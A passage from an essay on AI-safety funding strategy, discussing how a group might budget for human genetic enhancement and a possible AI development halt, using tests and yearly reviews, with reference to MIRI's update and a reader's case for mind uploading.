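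MIRI's leaders say they would not have predicted the interest they found in the Senate, so they could hardly have written a test for it. For this reason, a group needs both tests and regular reviews, perhaps held once a year, where anyone can argue that something unexpected should change the division.

Enhancement fits this system badly because none of the four tests concerns genetics, and the work has to start before anyone knows whether there will be a halt. A reader of MIRI's update made a similar case for mind uploading, which would mean running a human mind on a computer. The reader argued that people could wait for a pause to begin if it would last indefinitely, but that if it might be short or fragile, they should start building the field beforehand so that trained researchers are ready to use the time.

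A group that accepts this argument, but doubts that enhancement will be ready in time, could give enhancement a small budget that is protected from cuts based on the other tests. If governments began talks on verifying a halt, the group should increase the budgets for both enhancement and the halt, because the two bets depend on each other. Enhancement would also need its own longer-term tests, such as whether any team has made human eggs from skin cells without chromosomal errors by the end of 2030.
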